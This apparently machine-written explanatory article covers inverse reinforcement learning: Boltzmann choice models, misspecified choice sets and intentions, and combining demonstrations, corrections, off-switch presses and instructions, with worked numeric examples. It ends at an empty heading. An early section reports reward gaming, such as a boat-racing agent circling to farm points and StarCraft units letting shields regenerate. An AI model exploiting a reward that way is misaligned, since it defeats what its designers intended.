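# Wrong assumptions about a person's options and intentions in learning from demonstrations

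## What must a machine assume about a person before it can learn from what they do?

Methods for learning from demonstrations infer what a person wants from what the person does. A household robot might watch someone load a dishwasher, and a navigation service might study the routes that drivers take. Usually the machine tries to recover a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants, and then acts to score highly under it. Behaviour alone does not determine the rule, so the machine also needs a model of the person. That model can easily be wrong about which options the person was choosing among and whether the person was simply doing the task or trying to teach it.

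### Why designers infer rewards instead of writing them

In reinforcement learning, a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a reward function to score its attempts. Some tasks have an obvious reward function, such as chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody has a comparably short formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a person balances several aims at once and would struggle to write down exactly how much of one they would give up for another.

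Designers who write a reward function by hand often find that it rewards something they did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained a program using the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In a StarCraft II combat task, the designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, and the trained units learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

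Most people could show what they wanted in these games far more easily than they could write it down. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer supplies examples of good behaviour, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain them. Each example is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as one route from start to goal. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person carries out while the learner observes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the machine can then train on the recovered reward function as if someone had written it by hand. Unlike a plain copy of the behaviour, a reward function also applies in situations that nobody demonstrated. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function for routes to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of the recommended routes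 by 16 to 24 per cent.

Ng and Russell, who formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), noted that it has too many solutions. A large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, including the useless one that scores everything zero. Skalse and Abate observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a false reward function is acceptable if the designer only wants to imitate a skill and the imitation comes out well, but not if the designer wants to know what the person is trying to achieve.

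### The choice rule

To get from behaviour back to reward, the learner needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour in the first place. The simplest is that people always act optimally, which is hard to defend, since people make mistakes and work with limited information. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β:

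P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and C is the choice set, meaning the options the person chose from. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). For a given β in between, the odds of one option against another depend only on the gap in reward. With β = 4, an option that is better by 0.5 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen.

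The rule predates its use in robotics. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option, but that the reward includes considerations hidden from the observer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives it for a person who settles for something close to the best. The formula therefore treats an odd-looking choice the same way whether it was a slip or had a reason that the observer missed.

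The learner then runs the rule backwards with Bayes' theorem. It starts with a prior probability P(r) for each candidate reward function and, after seeing the choice c, updates to

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. In words: a reward function gains credibility to the extent that it made the observed choice likely, compared with its rivals.

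The numerator of the choice rule depends only on what the person did, but the denominator adds up everything they could have done, so the same act becomes different evidence when the list of alternatives changes. Bobu and colleagues show how strong this effect is with two equally good routes round an obstacle, one left and one right. The rule predicts that half of people go left. If two more routes are added on the right, nearly the same as the first, the prediction for the left drops to a quarter. When they showed such a set of routes to 37 people online, 41 per cent chose the left one, while the rule predicted 23 per cent (adjusted for a slight preference seen in a two-route trial). People apparently do not count near-duplicates as separate options, as the rule does.

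Sometimes the learner knows which options the person had, as when an experimenter offers two and asks for a preference. A demonstration comes with no such list, so the learner typically assumes that the person was choosing from all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues, whose framework extends the same rule to other kinds of feedback, call an unobserved choice set risky because the learner may get it wrong.

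### Two packs of peanuts

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the risk with a trip to the supermarket. The shop stocks an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. A robot watches a shopper buy the flashy pack, which is the only one the shopper noticed. We add numbers to the paper's example by supposing that the robot assigns even prior odds to two reward functions, "likes flashiness" and "likes value", and that β = 4.

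| Option | Reward if the shopper likes flashiness | exp(4 × reward) | Reward if the shopper likes value | exp(4 × reward) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flashy pack | 1 | 54.6 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Cheap pack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 54.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot knows that the shopper didn't see the cheap pack, the only options it considers are buying the flashy pack and buying nothing. A shopper who likes flashiness buys the flashy pack with probability 54.6 / 55.6, or 0.98. A shopper who likes value buys it with probability 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88, because flashy peanuts are still better than no peanuts. Both kinds of shopper would probably buy the flashy pack, so the purchase is weak evidence, and the robot's belief that the shopper likes flashiness rises from 0.50 to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.88), about 0.53.

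If the robot instead assumes that the shopper saw both packs, the probability of the purchase barely changes for a shopper who likes flashiness (54.6 / 56.6, or 0.96) but falls to 0.12 (7.4 / 63.0) for one who likes value. The robot's belief that the shopper likes flashiness rises to about 0.89.

The purchase and the numerators are the same in both calculations. Adding the cheap pack to the list raises the denominator for flashiness by 1, from 55.6, and the denominator for value by 54.6, from only 8.4. The robot has counted a rejection that never took place. The resulting error grows with β, which sets how reliably the robot assumes the shopper chooses well. The mistaken belief gets a probability of 0.65 when β = 1 and 0.99 when β = 10.

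### When the model of the person is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and the real person. In the peanut story, the learner is wrong about which options the person had. A learner can also be wrong about the person's intention, which matters because the same act means different things when someone is doing a task and when they are teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a person who keeps to the pavement beside a lawn. If the person is just walking somewhere, this is weak evidence that the grass is off limits. It is much stronger evidence if the person is showing a robot where it may walk, since a teacher who thought the grass was fine would have crossed it.

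Better psychology can shrink these mismatches, but Skalse and Abate argue that it will never realistically remove them all. A complete account of how preferences produce behaviour, they say, would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Milli and Dragan conclude that designers, who turned to learning because they could not specify the objective, may have taken on the equally hard job of specifying a model of the human.

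Researchers still disagree about how accurate the model of a person must be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so that gradually improving the model would be worthwhile. Skalse and Abate object that many of these results rest on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in ordinary cases. In their own analysis, the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but a mild mistake about how heavily a person discounts the future can badly distort the inferred reward.

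The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a learner's wrong assumptions about a person can matter more than the person's own mistakes. A learner that knew how its simulated people were irrational did fairly well. One that treated them all as Boltzmann-rational did much worse, and this gap was far larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to see. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. The peanut example involved the same error, caused by dull packaging rather than distance.

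Regret measures such errors by the reward a learner loses when it acts on what it has inferred instead of on some better standard, so the amount depends on the standard chosen. Freedman and colleagues compare the robot with one that saw the same choice but had the right choice set. Suppose the peanut shopper in fact likes value and sends the robot to buy the next pack. At a belief of 0.89, the robot buys the flashy pack and gets a reward of 0.5, when the cheap pack would have brought 1. It has lost 0.5 compared with a robot that fully knew the shopper's wishes. But a robot with the right choice set, at a belief of 0.53, would also have bought the flashy pack, which has an expected reward of 0.76 against 0.47 for the cheap one. The regret is therefore zero by the standard of Freedman and colleagues. It can even be negative, when a wrong assumption happens to move the learner's belief closer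 to the truth.

More evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose the shopper, still unaware of the cheap pack, returns to the shop before the robot has bought anything and this time buys nothing. A shopper who likes value buys nothing on about 12 per cent of trips, and one who likes flashiness on fewer than 2 per cent, so the robot with the right list lowers its belief in "likes flashiness" to 0.14 and buys the cheap pack. The robot with the wrong list expects both kinds of shopper to buy something almost every time, so it learns almost nothing from this trip, and its belief in "likes flashiness" ends at 0.90. The regret is now 0.5 by either standard.

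The robot cannot tell from the update itself that it has made a mistake. The flashy pack was on its list, and the Boltzmann rule gives every listed option some probability, so Bayes' theorem always returns an answer. That answer only ranks the candidate reward functions against one another. If the shopper had picked something missing from the list, the robot would have seen an event it considered impossible, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. Even a perfect fit does not show that the assumptions are right. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one reference action in each state so that they can work out the rest. Rawat and Rust point out that if this assumption is wrong, the model can match observed behaviour exactly while the estimated rewards are false. The mistake may then become apparent only when circumstances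 change and people do not do what the model predicted.

A designer who kept records could eventually catch the peanut error. With the wrong list, the robot's model predicts that either kind of shopper will leave empty-handed on fewer than 2 trips in 100, but this shopper does so on about 12. Detecting that difference takes many trips, and a robot that learns from a single demonstration has data from only one.

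## How can a demonstration, a correction and an off switch all be read as choices?

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about what a person wants from a robot. People also push the robot's arm aside, tell the robot to keep off the rug, or reach for the off switch. Jeon and colleagues found that the same choice rule can describe all of these actions, including demonstrations. To use their framework, reward-rational implicit choice, a designer has to specify which options the person was choosing among and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

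### Options and groundings

The options form the choice set C, as before. It is explicit if the person saw a list, and implicit if the designer has to work out what else the person could have done.

A reward function scores trajectories, and a push or a sentence is not a trajectory. The designer therefore supplies a grounding function, written ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories if the option leaves several open. Each option earns the average reward of the behaviour it stands for, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

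P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))])

E stands for the average. In comparisons and demonstrations, the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. The table lists the choice sets and groundings that Jeon and colleagues propose for eight kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from (C) | What each option stands for (ψ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
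| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have carried out | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then standing still until time runs out. Nothing: the planned trajectory |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, each equally likely |
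| Proxy reward (a reward function written for some training situations) | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training when it follows that reward function |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected it to do |
| Initial state of the world | Every state the robot could have found | All past human trajectories that end in that state, each equally likely |

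Corrections have the most elaborate grounding. A person pushes the robot's arm at one moment, but presumably objects to more than that one point on its path. The robot looks for the trajectory closest to its original one that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new position. It measures distance in a way that links neighbouring moments, so the whole path bends. With ordinary distance, only the touched point would move, and the path would have a spike.

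A proxy reward is evidence about the true reward function, but it can be incomplete. If the training rooms contained no rugs, a function that ignores rugs worked as well there as one that penalises them, so the robot should stay unsure about rugs. Punishment has an unusual grounding because people tend to judge a robot against the behaviour they expected, which the robot may never have seen. The initial state is evidence because people have been living in it. A spotless carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have taken care to walk round the carpet.

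Some rows fit the framework less closely than others. The original method for initial states adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state. The framework instead averages the rewards of those pasts and puts the average in the exponent, which gives different numbers. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they had to modify the earlier methods for initial states, off switches, and reward and punishment to express them all with one rule, and they do not expect the rule to cover every kind of feedback.

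### What a longer list of options adds

As β goes to infinity, the person always picks one of the best options, and the choice rule becomes a set of inequalities:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

The learner keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of the person's choices. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the reward depends on walking on the rug, dirtying it, and reaching a goal. Suppose a person compares a route round the rug with a route across it and prefers the first. The learner can then discard every reward function under which walking on the rug is good. The comparison gives no information about the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of a route round the rug lets the learner discard more reward functions, because the person could also have stopped short of the goal or clipped the edge of the rug and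 dirtied it.

The demonstration is more informative only because its list of alternatives is longer, and each alternative the person did not have may add a false inequality. If the robot in the supermarket wrongly lists the cheap pack of peanuts as an option, the purchase implies that the flashy pack is at least as good as the cheap one. The robot then rules out "likes value", and no later purchase can restore it.

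Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in leaving the choice set implicit. The learner benefits from a person's search through far more options than anyone could display, but it may assume the wrong set. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

Researchers disagree about which options to list even for fairly simple acts. For corrections, the table assumes that the person could have pushed the robot anywhere. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume only two options, the corrected trajectory and what the robot was going to do. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds to the options, because a person who dislikes a robot's path can also move the objects in its way. *Learning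 from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the timing of the correction as evidence, by comparing the robot's behaviour at different moments before the person stepped in.

Even for demonstrations, the list of options is open to dispute. A person on a slippery floor cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance, because they do not know where each step will take them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time.

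### The off switch, step by step

An off switch appears to carry very little information. Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor to its charger. It has to cross two steps of bare floor, three steps of rug that spans the corridor, and a final step to the charger. The owner switches it off after two steps, at the edge of the rug.

The robot assigns equal prior probability to two reward functions, "rug matters" and "rug is fine". Both give 1 for reaching the charger, but "rug matters" also subtracts 1 for each step on the rug. Let β = 1.

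1. The owner had two options, to press the switch or to do nothing.
2. Pressing the switch stands for a trajectory in which the robot waits on the bare floor for the remaining four steps. Doing nothing stands for one in which it crosses the rug and reaches the charger.
3. Waiting earns 0 under either reward function. Carrying on earns 1 − 3 = −2 if the rug matters and 1 if it is fine.
4. By the choice rule, the owner presses the switch with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, if the rug matters, and 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27, if it is fine.
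5. By Bayes' theorem, the belief that the rug matters rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

The robot can then use what it has learned about rugs in other rooms.

Suppose the owner is slow and presses the switch one step later, when the robot is already on the rug. Under the grounding, this counts as choosing to have the robot stand on the rug for the three remaining steps. Including the step already taken on the rug, that trajectory earns −4 if the rug matters, whereas continuing to the charger would have earned −2. The robot's belief that the rug matters therefore falls to 0.31, even though the owner pressed the switch to protect the rug.

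Ghosal and colleagues model the same switch differently. They assume that the owner knows the planned route and picks one of all the possible moments to stop, after which the trajectory ends. In *MAVRL*, by Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), the chance of a press at each moment grows with the mistakes the robot has made so far, and the press is not treated as a choice between options. A mistake is an action worth less than the best one available. The table applies all three models to the corridor.

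| Model of the switch | Belief that the rug matters after a press at the edge | After a press one step later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press or do nothing (Jeon and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Choose when to stop (Ghosal and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| React to mistakes (Baur and colleagues) | No answer: the press has probability zero | 1.00 |

The model based on mistakes works well for an owner who is slow to press the off switch, but it cannot explain an owner who presses it because they expect a mistake. Until the robot reaches the edge of the rug, it has done nothing wrong under either reward function, so the model does not allow for a press under either one.

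### Why an instruction gets a pragmatic reading

An instruction often permits behaviour the speaker did not want. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. People don't understand it that way, because anyone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Inferring what a speaker means from what they could have said instead is called pragmatic reasoning, and the choice rule produces it without anything added specifically for language.

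Suppose a robot beside a pond can walk round it, wade across or stand still. If its owner wants it on the far side and dry, walking round earns 1, standing still 0 and wading −1. If the owner wants it to stay put, standing still earns 1 and the other two earn 0. The owner can say "Do not go into the water", which permits standing still and walking round, or "Stay there", which permits only standing still.

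"Do not go into the water" stands for an even mix of standing still and walking round. Its average reward is 0.5 whichever the owner wants, so the robot can't tell from the literal meaning which one that is. "Stay there" has a reward of 1 if the owner wants the robot to stay put and 0 otherwise. With β = 4, an owner who wants the robot on the far side says "Do not go into the water" with probability 0.88, and one who wants it to stay put says it with probability 0.12. If the robot starts at even odds and hears this instruction, it comes to believe with probability 0.88 that it should walk round. It learns this only because the owner could have said "Stay there" and didn't. If "Stay there" were missing from the robot's list of possible instructions, its belief would not change.

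Jeon and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning in linguistics and psychology. The model starts with an imagined listener who takes every sentence literally. A speaker chooses the sentence that would work best on that listener, and a real listener infers from the choice what the speaker wanted. In the pond example, the grounding corresponds to the literal listener, the choice rule describes the speaker, and Bayes' theorem gives the real listener's conclusion.

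The grounding also depends on an assumption about the person's intention. In the table, an instruction stands for what a robot would do on hearing it, but a demonstration stands only for itself. Treating a demonstration as standing only for itself fits a literal demonstrator, who is just doing the task. For a pedagogic demonstrator, who picks behaviour for what it will teach, a better grounding would be whatever the robot does after watching.

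### Where the choice rule comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions over the options have that average shortfall, so they pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, to avoid adding further assumptions. By a standard theorem, this distribution is the Boltzmann rule, with exactly one value of β for each ε.

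Suppose a person chooses between two options worth 1 and 0, and falls short of the better option by ε on average. If ε is 0.1, the person picks the better option nine times in ten, which corresponds to β = ln 9, or about 2.2. If ε is 0.5, the person chooses at random and β is 0. If ε is above 0.5, β is negative and the person tends to pick the worse option.

The argument shows what to assume about someone when all we know is their average shortfall, but it does not show that people choose this way. Simon's satisficer picks something above a threshold and may be indifferent between all the options that clear it. Under the Boltzmann rule, better options are more likely even above the threshold, and those below it still have some chance. If we know more about how people choose, we should include that knowledge, which will give a different distribution. The experiment by Bobu and colleagues,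 in which people treated near-identical routes as one option, provides this kind of knowledge.

Other derivations also have gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that marketing researchers widely use random-utility models, in which a person's valuation of each option varies randomly and the person picks the option they value most at the time. Pitis cites a proof that, when there are three or more options and their valuations vary independently, the odds between any two are unaffected by the others only if the variation follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, which produces the Boltzmann rule. With only two options, there are no others to affect the odds, so this requirement does not single out the exponential form. The argument therefore supports the rule least for comparisons between two trajectories.

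No derivation determines the value of β either. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the product of β and the rewards from a person's choices. Saying that a person has β = 2 is therefore meaningful only for a given reward scale.

### Adding up different kinds of feedback

Once every kind of feedback has a probability under each reward function, a learner can combine them by multiplication:

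P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. Jeon and colleagues try this in a simulation with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer first writes a reward function that works in two training scenes. Many of the 1,371 candidate weightings produce the same behaviour there, but some of them give the wrong trajectory in two new scenes. The designer then improves one trajectory and answers one comparison, after which every remaining candidate gives the right trajectory in all four scenes.

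Multiplication assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is known, meaning that nothing else about the person affects more than one of them. This is reasonable if the robot asks for one kind of feedback at a time and the person's errors are unrelated. It fails if one misunderstanding affects several choices. Suppose the peanut shopper goes back and buys the flashy pack again, still unaware of the cheap one. A robot that wrongly includes the cheap pack in the shopper's options treats the two purchases as independent rejections of it, and its belief that the shopper likes flashiness rises from 0.89 to 0.99. With the right options, the belief would be 0.55.

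Recent work suggests that combining different kinds of feedback within one inference works better than combining separate results afterwards. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback and averaged their predictions. In one simulated locomotion task the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but in another it did no better than a typical one. Baur and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, using neural networks to approximate the resulting beliefs. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal, this joint method scored 95 in a grid world with a trap, while averaging separate models scored 47. Adding more kinds of feedback did not always help, since in a simulated moon landing demonstrations alone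 scored 116 and all four kinds together scored 94.

### How much to trust each kind

The value of β for each kind of feedback determines how much weight that feedback has in the product. When β is near zero, the probabilities hardly depend on the reward function, so the feedback has little effect. Many researchers have used one value for every kind of feedback, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues argue for measuring β separately for each kind, because it is usually much easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to steer a robot well.

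In their method's calibration phase, the researchers tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and find the β that makes the feedback most probable. They tested the method on simulated people in a grid of coloured squares, where the learner had to work out how much the person liked each colour. When the simulated people were very unreliable, a learner with the fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value.

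Assuming too high a β did a lot of harm, while assuming one that was too low did little. If a person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the learner assumes, though a low β leaves the learner less certain. If the person does make a mistake, its probability under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, and the learner ends up confident in a reward function under which the mistake was a good choice. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

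Fitting β also helped with some people who did not follow the Boltzmann rule. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments, regret fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the fitted value. A learner with a perfect model of the biases reached 0.05. Fitting made no difference for people who were too optimistic about outcomes.

The only test with real people had seven users, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. The fitted β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly.

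Baur and colleagues found a similar weak point when they made one kind of simulated feedback less reliable than the learner assumed. The learner that used all four kinds kept at least 90 per cent of its performance in two grid worlds when the less reliable kind was comparisons, ratings or stops. When it was demonstrations, the learner kept only 38 per cent in one world and 50 per cent in the other.

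### Which kind to ask for

A robot that can interpret several kinds of feedback can also choose which to request. Jeon and colleagues propose that it pick the kind with the highest expected information gain:

gain = E[log P(c | r) − log P(c)]

Here P(c) is the probability of an answer averaged over the robot's current beliefs, and E averages over the possible reward functions and answers. The gain is high if the candidate reward functions predict different behavior from the person. A designer can subtract a penalty for the person's time. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also accounts for the chance that the person will not respond to a request in a given format.

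Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in eight grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each square. The learner could ask ten questions in four of the worlds, and the researchers measured its regret in the other four, averaged over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at first and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but kept ruling out candidates. A learner with access to both started with demonstrations and moved on to comparisons. It ended with lower regret than a learner with demonstrations alone, and got there in fewer questions than one with comparisons alone.

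Larian and colleagues explain why this order is expected. A single demonstration is very informative because it shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting point. But demonstrations never rank two inferior trajectories against each other, or two that start in different places, while comparisons can do both. Demonstrations left the least uncertainty about the reward after five pieces of feedback, and comparisons left the least with unlimited feedback. Off switches left the most in both cases, because each press concerns only the rest of one trajectory. In a grid world with lava, however, off switches were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. People stopped the robot just as it was about to enter the lava, whereas most random pairs of trajectories did not differ in whether the robot entered it.

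Both of these results assume that people never make mistakes. When Ghosal and colleagues varied β, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback only for reliable people. For unreliable people, comparisons were better, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. Someone giving a demonstration has many options, most of which reveal little, and an unreliable person will often choose one of those. A comparison can leave out the uninformative options. The usual practice of asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later is therefore wrong for some people, and a robot that overestimates β will follow it when it shouldn't.

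Comparisons can also fill gaps in earlier teaching. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot identifies which aspects of a task the person's earlier input left unclear, targets its comparisons at those aspects, and tells the person what to look for. In simulation, targeting comparisons this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions.

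### Choosing how to respond

When several kinds of feedback are available at once, the person also decides which to use. Someone who switches a robot off has decided against pushing it onto a better path, perhaps because there was no better path. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and treat it as one more reward-rational choice, made in two stages. The person picks a kind of feedback i, with choice set Cᵢ, and then an option c within it:

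P(c | r) = P(Cᵢ | r) × P(c | r, Cᵢ)

P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the average reward the person can expect from using feedback of kind i, allowing for their own mistakes within it, and the sum runs over all the kinds available. The new parameter β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the best kind. (The full formula adds up all the kinds of feedback that contain c, but usually there is only one.)

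Suppose the owner in the corridor example could also have pushed the robot, but every possible push would still have sent it across the rug to the charger. If the rug matters, the off switch has an expected reward of −0.24 and pushing has −2. If it doesn't matter, the off switch has 0.73 and pushing has 1. With β₀ = 1, the owner chooses the off switch with probability 0.85 if the rug matters and 0.43 if it doesn't. Multiplying these probabilities into the earlier calculation raises the belief that the rug matters from 0.77 to 0.87.

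Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with lava between the robot and its goal. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so the best response was to switch the robot off. In another, it was better to correct the robot's path. A learner that accounted for the meta-choice became more confident in the first layout that lava was bad. In the second, it learned more about how important the goal was, because the person could have switched the robot off but didn't. This learner had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀.

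The learner knew the true β₀ in that test, but in a further simulation the researchers gave it wrong values. It did badly when the person picked the kind of feedback at random (a true β₀ of 0) and it took the pick to be deliberate. Its beliefs ended up far from what they should have been, and its expected regret was high. For people who chose with at least moderate care, a wrong β₀ distorted the learner's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice if a person seems to be bad at it. Ignoring it amounts to setting β₀ to 0, which makes every kind of feedback equally likely under every reward function, so the first stage cancels out.

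People also choose a kind of feedback for reasons unrelated to the robot's reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an experiment in which people usually preferred to re-rank a robot's suggestions when there were many possible actions, and to improve a trajectory slightly when the task was complex. A learner that doesn't model effort would treat these preferences as evidence about the goal. Jeon and colleagues suggest including effort in the model, though they don't include it in their experiments.

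The list of available kinds of feedback is also an implicit choice set. An owner who didn't know that the robot responds to pushes did not decide against pushing it, just as the shopper did not decide against the cheap peanuts. A robot that treats the lack of a push as a decision will assign a probability of 0.87 to the rug mattering, when the evidence supports only 0.77.

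## What goes wrong when the learner has the wrong list of options?

Some mistakes about a person's options do far more harm than others. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out in 2017 that a learner may draw strange conclusions if it thinks someone could have taken an action that was in fact unavailable. It may conclude, for instance, that the person strongly values not taking that action. Building on this, Freedman and colleagues classified the ways a learner's list of options can be wrong and tested each class in simulation. They found that one class can teach a robot the opposite of what the person wants, while others make no difference on average.

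The person chooses from a list of options, C_H. The robot's list, C_R, contains the options the robot thinks the person had, which may be quite different from what the robot itself can do. The robot applies Bayes' theorem as if the person had chosen from C_R.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues label each kind of mismatch with a letter and a number. The letter depends on which list contains the best option, meaning the one on either list that best fits what the person really wants. In class A both lists include it, and in class B only the robot's list does. The number is 1 if the robot's list is a shortened version of the person's, 2 if it is an extended version, and 3 if each list has an option the other lacks.

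A commuter's journey home (not an example from the paper) can illustrate all five classes. The commuter wants to get home quickly, so the train is worth 1, the bus 0.5 and walking 0. The robot initially considers this reward function, "wants speed", and its reverse, "wants a long journey", equally likely. Under the reverse, walking is worth 1 and the train 0. β is 4. The commuter takes the train in the A rows of the table, and takes the bus in the B rows because the train isn't on their list of options.

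| Class | Person's list | Robot's list | How it might happen | Belief in "wants speed", using the person's list | Using the robot's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Train, bus, walk | Train, bus | The robot thinks the walk is too far for the commuter | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| A2 | Train, bus | Train, bus, walk | The robot doesn't know that the commuter has sprained an ankle | 0.88 | 0.98 |
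| A3 | Train, bus | Train, walk | The robot doesn't know about the ankle or the bus | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| B2 | Bus, walk | Train, bus, walk | The commuter hasn't heard that a railway station has opened | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| B3 | Bus, walk | Train, bus | The commuter hasn't heard about the station, and the robot thinks the walk is too far | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the A rows, the commuter takes the option that is fastest on both lists, so the robot becomes fairly sure of the truth with either list. In the B2 row, the robot thinks the commuter turned down both a faster option and a slower one, which cancel out, so it learns nothing. In the B3 row, the robot thinks the commuter turned down only a faster option, so it becomes as confident of the wrong answer as it should have been of the right one.

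Class B1 cannot occur. In class B, the robot's list includes an option that the person's list lacks, which is impossible when the robot's list is a shortened version of the person's.

The classification leaves out cases where the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, such as a taxi, because the choice reveals the error at once and the robot can switch to a safe default. Freedman and colleagues also leave out cases where only the person's list includes the best option, because a person who always picks the best option would take it and reveal the error. But real people make mistakes. If a commuter could have called a taxi but boards the bus out of habit, the robot gets no sign that its list is wrong, and this mismatch doesn't fit any of the five classes.

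A safe default may also be impractical, because people may choose options outside the robot's list so often that the robot would spend much of its time in the default. Transport researchers use programs to generate the routes a traveller might have considered. Ton, Duives and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating a data-driven approach for choice set identification*, collected published error rates for several such programs on real road networks. The programs missed between 26 and 80 per cent of the routes that travellers actually took. Allowing longer lists reduced the misses only slowly, from 37 per cent with up to 20 routes to 27 per cent with up to 100 for cars in Zurich. Longer lists may also include more routes that nobody considered.

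### The gridworld experiment

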